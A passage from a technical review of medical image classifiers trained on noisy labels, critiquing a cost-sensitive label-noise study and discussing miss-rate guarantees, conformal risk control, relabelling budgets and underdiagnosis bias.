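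Pereira and Cordeiro call this a collapse and warn that a risk metric on its own can hide it. They sensibly recommend looking at misses and false alarms separately. The paper doesn't compare against the flag-everyone rule, which has a cost of only 0.80 on this dataset. That comparison would also have exposed the problem.

The network flagged many patients even though symmetric noise shouldn't move a threshold of 0.5. At 40% noise, the ideal output is 0.40 for a certainly healthy patient and 0.60 for a certainly diseased one. Both are close to 0.5, so a small bias in a trained network can push a large group of patients across the threshold. Nothing similar happened on PathMNIST, which Pereira and Cordeiro attribute to its much larger training set (89,996 images against 7,007). For DivideMix, a second possible cause is its pull towards equal class shares, since only 20% of these images are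 malignant.

### What the twentyfold weight changed

The next table gives expected costs at a cost ratio of 20, recalculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| | DermaMNIST, 0% | 20% | 40% | PathMNIST, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| – with weight | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 0.87 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| GMM filter | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
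| – with weight | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Co-teaching | 1.08 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| – with weight | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DivideMix | 1.18 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| – with weight | 0.48 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| UNICON | 1.18 | 1.36 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| – with weight | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
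| Flag everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With correct labels, the weight reduced the expected cost of every method on DermaMNIST. With noisy labels, it helped UNICON and Co-teaching in all four settings and the GMM filter in one, but made ordinary training and DivideMix worse in all four. The abstract's statement that cost-sensitive training "significantly reduces clinical risk" holds in all of these settings for two of the five methods.

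Weighted UNICON has the lowest expected cost in every column (tied with DivideMix where the labels are correct), which it achieves by flagging many healthy patients. On DermaMNIST at 20% noise, it missed only 9 of 392 cancers but flagged 950 of 1,613 healthy patients. It was still useful because only 1.3% of the patients it cleared had cancer, well below the 4.8% at which follow-up becomes worthwhile.

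Whether weighted UNICON is the best classifier depends heavily on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed cancer is considered than a false alarm. On PathMNIST at 40% noise, weighted UNICON found 148 more cancers than unweighted ordinary training but raised 1,635 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra cancer. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice when the cost ratio is below 11.

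Co-teaching with the weight went further in the same direction, reaching a sensitivity of 0.968 but a specificity of 0.192 on PathMNIST at 40% noise. Of the roughly 1,114 patches it cleared, 53 (4.8%) were malignant. That is the break-even share at this cost ratio, so the classifier's expected cost is the same as that of flagging every patch.

UNICON builds on DivideMix, but the weight had opposite effects on the two methods. Pereira and Cordeiro attribute the difference to UNICON's class-by-class selection. This is plausible, but UNICON also adds a label-free loss, and they didn't test a version with only one of these features.

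### Why did the weight sometimes cause more misses?

At 20% or 40% symmetric noise, an ideal network trained with a weight of 20 should flag everyone. Only two weighted networks came close to doing so, one trained with Co-teaching and one with ordinary training, both on PathMNIST at 40% noise. In 9 of the 20 noisy comparisons, the weight lowered sensitivity instead. Under ordinary training on DermaMNIST at 20% noise, sensitivity fell from 0.686 to 0.599, which meant 34 more missed cancers.

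Memorisation could explain this, and the published figures allow a rough test. Imagine a network that gives each test image the recorded label of the most similar training image. If its balanced accuracy with correct labels is b, its balanced accuracy at a symmetric noise rate ρ is

0.5 + (1 − 2ρ)(b − 0.5).

The table compares this prediction with the results, taking b from the run with correct labels.

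| | 20% noise, predicted | 20% noise, observed | 40% noise, predicted | 40% noise, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST, ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| DermaMNIST, with weight | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| PathMNIST, ordinary training | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| PathMNIST, with weight | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The weighted networks score about the same as a network that copies its noisy labels would. The unweighted networks score well above that level, especially on PathMNIST.

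Byrd and Lipton observed that weighting lost its effect after long training. If the weight had lost all its effect on DermaMNIST at 20% noise, and the network had memorised its labels, the sensitivity should be about 0.63 and the specificity 0.72. The weighted network had 0.60 and 0.71. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weighting faded on CIFAR-10 photographs.

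The effect of the weights can't have faded completely everywhere. On PathMNIST at 40% noise, the weighted network still flagged 78% of healthy patches, far more than it would have if it had only reproduced its labels. Byrd and Lipton also report that in ResNets, the family of networks used here, some effect of the weights remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Larger training steps are another possible explanation, because a weight of 20 multiplies the average loss several times unless the developer rescales it. But with correct labels, the weight barely changed the AUC of ordinary training (0.897 to 0.890 on DermaMNIST, 0.961 to 0.962 on PathMNIST), while with 40% label noise on PathMNIST it cut the AUC from 0.922 to 0.649. This suggests that larger steps don't damage the ranking on their own, though they may make the model memorise wrong labels faster.

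One possible reason why only the weighted networks would have memorised is that their results come from a later stage of training than those of the unweighted networks. Pereira and Cordeiro don't say which of the 200 passes they report. If they kept the version of each network that scored best on the validation images, an unweighted network would do best early, before it memorised anything. A weighted network would flag nearly everyone at that stage and have a balanced accuracy near 0.5. Its score would rise only later, as memorisation reduced the weight's effect, so its best version would come late in training. This is speculation, but a plot of misses against training time would show whether it is right.

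The comparison between ordinary and robust training also depends on when training stops. By the same rough formula, a network that had fully memorised the PathMNIST labels at 40% noise would miss about 720 cancers, nearly twice as many as Co-teaching. If ordinary training missed only 307 because correct validation labels were used to choose the stopping point, the experiment understates the benefit of robust methods, since many hospitals can't provide such labels.

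Ma and colleagues measured how much correct validation labels matter, though they looked at accuracy across all nine tissue types rather than missed cancers specifically. With half the PathMNIST training labels flipped at random, noisy validation labels worked nearly as well as correct ones for choosing a checkpoint. Ordinary training scored 93.0% at the checkpoint chosen with noisy labels and 93.8% at its best. On CheXpert, which has real label errors, the checkpoint chosen with noisy labels scored 34.3%, compared with 43.1% at the best checkpoint and 37.1% at the end of training.

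### A moved threshold would probably have done better

Pereira and Cordeiro compare weighted with unweighted training but use a fixed threshold for flagging images, apparently 0.5. They had correct validation labels for both datasets, including 2,477 malignant patches in PathMNIST, so they could have chosen a better threshold for each unweighted network.

The published AUC limits how badly that could have gone. The area above a ROC curve is 1 − AUC. If every threshold had an expected cost of at least c, the curve would have to leave a triangle of area c²/(2rπ(1 − π)) above it, where r is the cost ratio and π the prevalence. The lowest cost over all thresholds therefore can't exceed

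√(2rπ(1 − π)(1 − AUC)).

For PathMNIST at a cost ratio of 20, this gives the following limits for Co-teaching.

| Noise on PathMNIST | Co-teaching without weight, best threshold | Best weighted method, as published |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | at most 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 20% | at most 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 40% | at most 0.51 | 0.73 |

At every noise level, the unweighted Co-teaching network has a threshold that beats every weighted method in the study. With correct labels, even ordinary training has a threshold with a cost of at most 0.53. A threshold chosen on validation images would do somewhat worse on the test images than the best one, but Co-teaching's margin at 40% noise is wide.

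For DermaMNIST, the formula is inconclusive because it gives limits above 0.80, which is no better than flagging everyone. A rougher estimate assumes that the scores of malignant and benign lesions form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, unweighted Co-teaching at 20% noise would have a best expected cost of about 0.66. This is well below the 1.06 it reached with the weight but above weighted UNICON's 0.56.

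The study most needed a comparison between cost-sensitive training and a lower decision threshold, because this bears directly on the conclusion that cost-sensitive training makes robust methods safer. On the larger dataset, a lower threshold would apparently have made them even safer.

### Errors in the published figures

Pereira and Cordeiro state that weighted UNICON has an average expected cost of 0.50 on DermaMNIST and 2.00 on PathMNIST. Their results table also gives 0.50 for DermaMNIST, but it gives 0.62 for PathMNIST.

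The likely cause is a second formula, which adds 20 times the miss rate to the false-alarm rate without weighting either by how common the class is. This formula gives an average of 2.01 for PathMNIST, and the axes of the paper's PathMNIST graphs also fit its scale. Lower scores are better, and flagging everyone would score exactly 1, which is lower than any PathMNIST result in the study. The formula also changes the winner at 40% noise to weighted Co-teaching, which would score 1.45, compared with 2.29 for weighted UNICON.

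The paper's headline claim is a 57% reduction in risk "over the baseline", its name for ordinary training. But the 57% matches a comparison with unweighted UNICON, on the same mixed scales (from 2.91 to 1.26). Applying the stated formula throughout gives an average risk over both datasets of 0.56 for weighted UNICON and 1.06 for ordinary training, a 47% reduction. Flagging everyone gives an average of 0.79, so weighted UNICON's risk is 29% lower than that.

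DivideMix and UNICON also match to three decimals on all five measures in 5 of their 12 pairs of entries. This is almost impossible for two separately trained networks on thousands of images. Both entries for weighted UNICON with correct labels are among these matching pairs and may be DivideMix's results. Weighted UNICON's four results with noisy labels are not affected and are still the lowest in their columns.

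Those four have smaller problems. On PathMNIST, the table lists a balanced accuracy of 0.757 for weighted UNICON at both noise levels, but its sensitivity and specificity imply 0.784 at 20% noise and 0.765 at 40%. The correct value for weighted DivideMix at 40% noise is 0.757, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row.

On DermaMNIST at 40% noise, weighted UNICON has a sensitivity of 0.987 and a specificity of 0.474, but an AUC of only 0.706. These figures are consistent only if, among the patients it flags, the network scores a malignant lesion above a benign one about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The AUC may come from a different point in training than the other two figures. If all three do belong together, the network's scores separate flagged patients from the rest but don't help decide which of the flagged patients, who make up 62% of the total, should be seen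 first.

The best result in the study comes from the row with the most errors, so it needs a rerun before anyone relies on it. The errors don't look like an attempt to favor the method, since the 2.00 makes UNICON look worse than it was.

### How far the results reach

The paper reports no repeat runs, so the differences between methods may partly reflect chance in training. Counting only sampling error in the test images, and assuming the two networks' errors are independent, Co-teaching's 67 extra misses on PathMNIST are nearly three standard errors from zero, and its 27 extra misses on DermaMNIST are about two. Variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty. Ma and colleagues trained each network three times, and with half the PathMNIST labels flipped, Co-teaching's accuracy had a standard deviation of five points when they used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop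 training. Co-teaching's lead of 0.002 in balanced accuracy is too small to distinguish from variation of that size. The large collapses are harder to attribute to chance, though another run might not collapse in the same cell.

LNMBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, is the closest independent study. It includes the same two datasets and two of the same robust methods, but it measures accuracy over all the original classes and doesn't use cost weights, so its results can't confirm the counts of missed cancers.

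A related experiment from the same laboratory had a similar result. In *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, Falcao and Cordeiro studied methods that make a trained network forget some of its training images, for example because patients have withdrawn their consent. One of these methods, SalUn, trains the network on wrong labels for the images to be forgotten. When there are only two classes, this means that every malignant image to be forgotten gets the label "benign".

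After 20% of the DermaMNIST training images were removed, SalUn and a network retrained from scratch had the same balanced accuracy, 0.80. Their sensitivities imply that SalUn missed about 110 of the 392 cancers and the retrained network about 90. Falcao and Cordeiro then changed SalUn to push the network towards uncertainty on malignant images instead of towards calling them benign, and the misses fell to about 86. The same change might help noise-robust methods that relabel suspect images, but Falcao and Cordeiro didn't test that. At a cost ratio of 20, all three networks still had a higher misclassification cost than flagging everyone.

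The retrained network used images 128 pixels wide, twice the width in the label-noise study. Its AUC was 0.90, almost the same as the 0.897 from ordinary training on 64-pixel images with correct labels. Low resolution is therefore probably not the main reason for the many misses on DermaMNIST, although clinical photographs contain far more detail than either size preserves.

A PathMNIST image is one small patch of tissue from a slide that yields many, so a model can miss a cancerous patch without missing the patient's cancer. In DermaMNIST, the malignant group includes actinic keratosis, which doctors usually regard as a precursor of cancer, and the same cost ratio applies to it and to melanoma.

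A malignant share of 20–25% is closer to that of a specialist clinic, although Pereira and Cordeiro describe it as representative of screening. In the earlier example of a screening programme with 0.5% prevalence, weighted UNICON would have an expected cost of 0.59 if it had the same error rates as on DermaMNIST at 20% noise. That is about six times the expected cost of flagging nobody.

The largest gap is that Pereira and Cordeiro didn't test labels from people who mainly overlook cancer. They treat symmetric and asymmetric noise as the same when there are only two classes. With labels that mostly miss cancers, the correct weight could be above 20 instead of far below it, so the weight used in this experiment may not do the same harm.

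## Can a limit on missed disease be guaranteed when labels are noisy?

With as few as 59 correctly labelled diseased cases, a developer can guarantee a limit on the share of diseased patients a classifier misses, such as 5%. When labels are noisy, whether the guarantee holds depends on the kind of error. If healthy images are labelled diseased, the limit becomes stricter than intended, so the guarantee still holds but there are more false alarms. The guarantee can fail when diseased images are labelled healthy, if labellers overlook the same lesions as the classifier.

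### Capping misses instead of pricing them

A cost ratio is hard to choose, as shown by the survey answers, which ranged from 6 to 2,250 false alarms per miss. Neyman–Pearson classification, which is modeled on hypothesis testing, doesn't need one. The developer caps the miss rate, the share of diseased patients whom the classifier labels disease-free, and then looks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the cap.

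The miss rate doesn't depend on prevalence, so a cap set in a clinic also holds in a screening programme if diseased patients look the same in both. But a classifier can meet the cap and still be useless, for example by flagging everyone, which meets any cap. Classifier E from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 98%, so it meets a cap of 5%, yet it would still do more harm than good in the screening programme at a cost ratio of 20.

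The cap also implies how many false alarms the developer will accept to prevent one miss. Tightening it from 5% to 2% prevents 6 misses among 200 diseased patients. If that causes 300 more false alarms, a developer who chooses the tighter cap is in effect treating one miss as at least as bad as 50 false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from ranked scores

Lowering the decision threshold until a classifier misses no more than 5% of held-out diseased cases doesn't guarantee that its true miss rate is within a 5% cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate of the more serious error below 5%, because a threshold that only just meets the cap on one sample is about as likely to be too high as too low.

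The algorithm sets its threshold with a safety margin. It keeps half of the diseased cases out of training, scores them with the trained model and ranks the scores. In the simplest version, the threshold is the lowest of these scores, and the classifier flags every patient who scores at least that high.

To see what this guarantees, imagine the score below which exactly 5% of all diseased patients fall. The threshold breaks the cap only if every held-out case scores above that point. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so for n independent cases the chance is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. A developer therefore needs 59 verified diseased cases to promise a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. A cap of 10% needs 29 cases and a cap of 1% needs 299. (The preprint gives 45 for the 10% cap, having swapped it with the figure for a 5% cap at 90% confidence.)

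The calculation works for any model and any distribution of scores, but it requires independent cases, so 59 images from ten patients aren't enough. Splitting the diseased cases in half doubles the number needed to 118. The 13 or so hernias in Pedreira and colleagues' validation set would support a cap no lower than about 21%.

More cases allow a higher threshold. With 200 cases, the threshold can be the fifth-lowest score, so the classifier misses 4 of them. The developer has to keep misses to 2% in the sample to promise at most 5% in patients. With only 59 cases, the single lowest-scoring case sets the threshold, and if that case is a healthy patient mislabeled as diseased, the classifier may flag almost everyone.

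### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker promise that usually causes fewer false alarms. Applied to missed disease, the procedure takes n held-out diseased cases, called the calibration set, and picks the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap.

With 59 cases and a cap of 5%, the threshold is the third-lowest score, so the classifier may miss two of the 59. A new diseased patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 60 places when ranked with the others. The classifier misses that patient only if the score is among the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/60, or 5%. The procedure can work with as few as 19 cases.

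| With 59 diseased cases and a 5% cap | Neyman–Pearson | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | lowest score | third-lowest score |
| Calibration cases missed | 0 | 2 |
| True miss rate, averaged over possible calibration sets | 1.7% | 5% |
| Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | 4.8% | 43% |

The last row, calculated from the binomial distribution, matters most to a hospital because it has only one calibration set and can't rely on an average over many. Under conformal risk control, the hospital has a 43% chance of using a classifier that misses more than 5% of diseased patients.

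The method also works for other measures of harm, provided that the harm never increases as the classifier flags more images. The miss rate meets this condition, but expected cost doesn't, because false alarms add to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely for measures that don't meet the condition.

A test of the method on images of gut polyps used 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it. With a 10% cap on the miss rate, the average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%. This rate measures missed pixels rather than missed patients, so a network that outlined the polyps perfectly in nine images and overlooked them entirely in the tenth would also score 10%. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the cap into training for the same kind of network, which cut the false-positive rate by 23–42% on average at the same limits on missed pixels.

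Both guarantees apply only to patients like those in the calibration set, and only to those patients as a group. Suppose half of the diseased patients have obvious lesions and half have subtle ones. A classifier that misses none of the obvious lesions and 10% of the subtle ones has a miss rate of 5%. In a screening programme where nine in ten lesions are subtle, the same classifier would miss 9%.

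### When healthy images carry the label "diseased"

So far we have assumed that every held-out label is correct. The next example has 1,000 held-out images, 200 of them diseased, with 20% symmetric label noise. The classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.95 and a true specificity of 0.80.

| True state | Labelled diseased | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 160 | 152 |
| Healthy | 160 | 32 |
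| Total | 320 | 184 |

The classifier flags 184 of the 320 images labelled diseased, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.575. In general, if a is the share of images labelled diseased that are really healthy,

apparent sensitivity = (1 − a) × sensitivity + a × (1 − specificity).

Here a is one half. The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors within each class. Under that assumption, the apparent sensitivity is higher than the true one only if the classifier flags healthy patients more often than diseased ones. Otherwise, the apparent miss rate is at least as high as the true one, so a threshold that brings the apparent rate under the cap also brings the true rate under it.

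Enforcing the cap with noisy labels can greatly increase false positives. To flag 95% of the images labelled diseased in this example, the classifier has to flag at least 90% of the healthy images mislabelled as diseased, even if it catches every diseased one. With correct labels, the same network could have met the cap by flagging 20% of healthy patients.

A test on language models shows how strong this caution can become. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model may decline to answer a question to keep its error rate under a limit. Randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the share of runs that broke the limit from 11% to zero. The paper calls this property "highly desirable", but the equivalent in a hospital is a classifier that sends nearly every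 patient for follow-up, which gives doctors little help in deciding who needs it.

### When labellers overlook subtle disease

Suppose instead that labellers sometimes call diseased images healthy but never the reverse, so a is zero. If they overlook diseased images at random, the images still labelled diseased are a representative sample of all diseased images, and the apparent sensitivity is correct. The only drawback is that the developer has fewer diseased cases to work with.

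Labellers don't overlook disease at random, though. In the earlier example of 100 diseased images, they missed 2 of the 50 obvious lesions and 28 of the 50 subtle ones. The 70 images still labelled diseased therefore contain 48 obvious lesions and 22 subtle ones, which makes them easier to classify than the full 100. If the classifier catches every obvious lesion and misses 16% of the subtle ones, its apparent miss rate on those 70 images is 5%, but its true miss rate on all 100 is 8%.

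That assumes the classifier finds the 28 overlooked lesions as easily as the other subtle ones. A network trained on labels from the same people may have learned to call those lesions healthy. If it calls all 28 healthy and flags the other 72, its true miss rate is 28%, but it flags all 70 images labelled diseased. The Neyman–Pearson calculation would then give an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate, with 97% confidence. Collecting more labels from the same people would raise the stated confidence without changing the true miss rate.

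A developer who knows roughly how much disease the labellers overlook can still state a worst case. If no healthy image is labelled diseased, the true miss rate is at most

ρ+ + (1 − ρ+) × apparent miss rate,

because at worst the classifier misses everything the labellers missed. With ρ+ at 3%, a true cap of 5% requires an apparent miss rate of at most 2.1%, which takes 144 diseased cases to establish instead of 59. With ρ+ at 30%, no threshold short of flagging everyone can guarantee a cap below 30% without further assumptions.

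### Removing the excess caution

Most of the methods that correct for noise address false "diseased" labels, where the cap already holds and the aim is to reduce false alarms. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapt the ranked-score algorithm to class-conditional noise. Let m₀ be the share of images labelled diseased that really are diseased, and m₁ the share of images labelled healthy that are really diseased. The apparent miss rate is then too high by

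(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (share flagged among images labelled diseased − share flagged among images labelled healthy).

In the example with 1,000 images, m₀ is 0.5 and m₁ is 0.059, and the classifier flags 57.5% of the first group and 24.4% of the second. Subtracting the excess of 37.5 percentage points from the apparent miss rate of 42.5% gives the true miss rate of 5%. The algorithm makes this subtraction for each candidate threshold, which leads to a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

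The guarantee depends on m₀ and m₁. Yao and colleagues simulated data in which 5% of the examples with each label were mislabeled. They set a cap of 10% and allowed the method to exceed it in up to 10% of runs. The table gives their results with 2,000 training examples per label.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Runs that broke the cap | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (noise ignored) | 0% | 26.8% |
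| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

When the noise was overestimated by two percentage points, missed disease exceeded the limit in nearly half of the runs. With only 200 examples per label, the same error led to violations in 13.6% of runs. More data made violations more common because it reduced random variation without fixing the incorrect noise correction.

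Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a deliberate underestimate of the noise. An unbiased estimate, which researchers normally want, isn't good enough because it will often be too high. T-Revision, an ordinary noise-correction method, did worse still. It exceeded the cap in 62% of runs, though it wasn't designed to respect one. It was also one of the two noise-rate methods that did poorly in Ma and colleagues' benchmark.

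Yao and colleagues also tested their method on 4,601 emails with artificially flipped labels, treating a genuine message classified as spam as the serious error. With one type of model, the correction reduced missed spam from 15.2% to 12.0% and still kept the rate of serious errors within the cap. They report no comparable test on medical images, and their noise model does not cover labellers who mainly miss subtle lesions.

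*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* also notes that an expert's underestimate may be so cautious that the correction achieves little. Its method estimates the noise from the data instead, but gives a weaker guarantee. The miss rate can exceed the cap by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows, and halving this excess takes four times as much data. The method also assumes that the log odds of disease are a weighted sum of image features, which the paper suggests taking from a pretrained network. It further assumes, as Yao and colleagues do, that noise depends only on the true class.

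### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises, gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, such as "melanoma or benign mole". The set contains the true diagnosis with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Coverage is normally an average over all patients, so high coverage doesn't guarantee few misses. If 5% of patients are diseased, a program that labels every patient "healthy" has 95% coverage and misses every case. To limit misses, a developer has to calibrate separately on diseased cases.

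In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues argued that noisy calibration labels usually do no harm. They used everyday photographs labelled by about 50 people and calibrated on one person's labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority's. The prediction sets became larger, so they contained the majority label about 93% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

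Another simulation in the preprint used ten classes, with 5% of the labels wrong. When the errors were spread evenly, coverage rose to about 94%. When examples of the rarest class were mislabelled as the most common one, coverage fell. The preprint describes this second pattern as "not uncommon in medical applications", where labellers are likely to mark rare abnormal cases as normal. Its abstract says that correction is unnecessary except in "pathological" cases, but those cases may be the norm in medical imaging.

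The journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), states that coverage is safe if the noise moves the label probabilities closer together without changing their order, and if each set contains the most likely labels. The paper extends the analysis to limits on false negatives. Labellers who overlook subtle disease violate the condition on noise, because they make the label "healthy" more certain than it should be.

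If the developer knows an upper limit on the noise, they can restore the guarantee by setting a stricter target. To keep errors below 5% when up to 3% of labels may be wrong, the developer aims for an error rate of about 2% on the noisy labels. The 2022 preprint's formula mistakenly adds the allowance for noise instead of subtracting it. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that the adjustment is very useful, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate.

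Later work mostly tries to shrink sets that noise has made too large. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) calls the standard method's caution "often excessive" and adapts the sets to the noise. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) estimates what each calibration score would have been with a correct label. It assumes that errors are spread evenly over the classes, at a rate the developer knows or can estimate. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with predictions that arrive one after another, and also assumes evenly spread errors and a known rate. With two classes, evenly spread errors are symmetric noise, which doesn't describe labellers who mainly miss disease.

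At least two of these works were tested on medical images. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* applies its correction to several standard medical image datasets, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tests its corrections on medical and everyday images. The polyp experiments also used medical images but treated the outlines as correct. The 2026 work also argues that earlier methods with guaranteed coverage can produce very large sets when there are many classes.

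None of these corrections can recover lesions that are missing from the calibration cases. Having an expert check only the images already labelled diseased would remove the false "diseased" labels and the excess caution they cause, but the 59 confirmed cases would still lean towards obvious disease. For the 5% cap to cover subtle lesions, the verified cases have to include disease that the routine labels missed, in about the proportion in which it occurs among patients.

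## What evidence would show that such a classifier is safe for patients?

The most direct evidence of safety is a count of the patients whom a classifier cleared but who later turned out to have had the disease. Collecting this evidence takes years and many thousands of patients. Until then, developers depend on tests with stored images. Wrong labels can distort the results of these tests, and a good average can hide a high miss rate in one group of patients.

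### Which diagnosis counts as correct?

Every test needs a reference standard, the method used to determine what each patient has. For medical images, it is usually a consensus of readers, a biopsy or the patient's later medical history.

A consensus removes careless mistakes but not shared ones. In the earlier example, labellers missed 4% of obvious lesions and 56% of subtle ones. If three such labellers judge each image independently and the majority decides, they miss only 0.5% of the obvious lesions but 59% of the subtle ones, more than a single labeller. If one vote for "diseased" were enough, they would miss 18% of the subtle lesions, but false "diseased" labels would rise from 2% of healthy images to about 6%. Adjudication, in which labellers discuss their disagreements or a senior expert settles them, may keep both missed lesions and false "diseased" labels low, because a labeller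 who saw the lesion can point it out. It can't correct the 18% of subtle lesions that all three labellers missed.

A biopsy is more reliable than follow-up for the tissue it samples, but doctors rarely biopsy patients whose images look normal. A test set made up only of biopsied patients therefore leaves out much of the disease that everyone overlooked, which makes the classifier's sensitivity look too high. Follow-up can include those patients, but a tumour found two years later may not have been visible on the original image. A study can combine the two by using biopsies for patients with suspicious images and follow-up for everyone else.

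*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared two sets of labels for 26,684 chest X-rays. A program had extracted the original labels from radiology reports, and a panel of radiologists later produced the second set by rereading the images for opacities that suggest pneumonia.

| Original label | Images | Radiologists found a pneumonia-like opacity |
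|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 808 | 367 (45%) |
| Consolidation or infiltration, without pneumonia | 12,539 | 3,988 (32%) |
| Other diseases only | 6,668 | 1,101 (17%) |
| No finding | 6,669 | 556 (8%) |

Part of the disagreement is about definition, because an opacity is not always pneumonia. For their experiments, Bernhardt and colleagues converted the original labels into a noisy yes-or-no set, partly by flipping 10% of the radiologists' labels in the ambiguous second row. In that set, 2,056 of the 6,012 images with opacities (34%) are labeled negative, and 1,296 of the 20,672 other images (6%) are labeled positive.

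Labels like these can make the worse of two classifiers look better. A classifier that reproduced the noisy labels exactly would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, although it would miss 34% of the opacities. A classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 82%, if its errors were unrelated to the label errors.

### Where to spend a limited relabelling budget

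Few hospitals can afford to have experts reread a whole dataset. Bernhardt and colleagues propose active label cleaning, in which a network trained on the noisy labels decides which images the experts see first. Each image gets the score

priority = loss of the current label − uncertainty of the prediction,

where uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Take an image labelled healthy. If the network gives it a 95% probability of disease, the loss is 3.00, the uncertainty is 0.20 and the priority is 2.80. At a probability of 60%, the priority is only 0.24. Clear contradictions therefore come before ambiguous images, which need more readers to settle. Experts label each selected image until one diagnosis has a majority, and the network can then learn from the corrections before it ranks the remaining images again. For the chest X-rays, Bernhardt and colleagues left out the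 uncertainty term because it had made little difference.

In their simulation, ranking the chest X-rays this way raised the share of correct labels from 87.4% to 90% with a third as many new annotations as choosing images at random. That meant correcting only about 680 labels, a fifth of the errors. The largest advantage in any of their experiments was fourfold. The simulated readers may also have been more reliable than real ones, because for every image they were more likely to be right than wrong.

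Relabelling can work as well as noise-robust training. ELR, a noise-robust method, reached 67.0% accuracy on a set of everyday photographs with 30% of the labels wrong. Ordinary training reached up to 70.9% after simulated experts relabelled about a third of the images.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels. They show why by comparing two networks on photographs in which 40% of the labels were wrong, with errors more likely on some images than others. One network, trained with Co-teaching, classified 69.9% of the images correctly, and the other 65.8%. Measured against the noisy labels, they scored 45.9% and 46.5%, so a developer would have chosen the worse network. After 10% of the test images were relabelled, the scores were almost equal, and after 20%, the better network led by 0.6 points. When the same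 amount of noise was symmetric, the better network scored higher even without relabelling.

Like small-loss selection, the method tends to miss label errors that the network shares. In the earlier example, it would rank last the 910 images that both the labellers and the network called healthy, including 28 with subtle lesions. An expert who reread a random 300 of the 910 would find about nine lesions, enough to show that some diseased images are labelled healthy and to estimate roughly how many. Some of the budget should therefore go to a random sample, even though most of its labels will turn out to be correct. Bernhardt and colleagues also advise against ranking test images with the classifier under test, because its errors would then influence which labels the experts check.

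### Who is missed?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three large public datasets, separately and as a combined set of 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a recorded finding whom the classifier labelled "no finding".

In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three with data on ethnicity and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often worse for patients in two of these groups. For example, the classifier missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rates. In the dataset from the US National Institutes of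 Health (NIH), underdiagnosis was more common among men and patients over 80, but the dataset contains few patients of that age and comes from a research hospital that selects its patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random label noise can't explain these gaps, because the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, and noise alone would tend to increase both. But the same pattern also appears when disease is rarer in one group. Suppose a faint shadow is half as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. An image with that shadow has a disease probability of 11% in a group where 20% of patients are diseased, and 2.6% in a group where 5% are. At a cost ratio of 20, the best threshold is 4.8%, so a classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities that applies this threshold to everyone flags the image in the first group but not in the second. It therefore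 misses a larger share of the disease in the second group.

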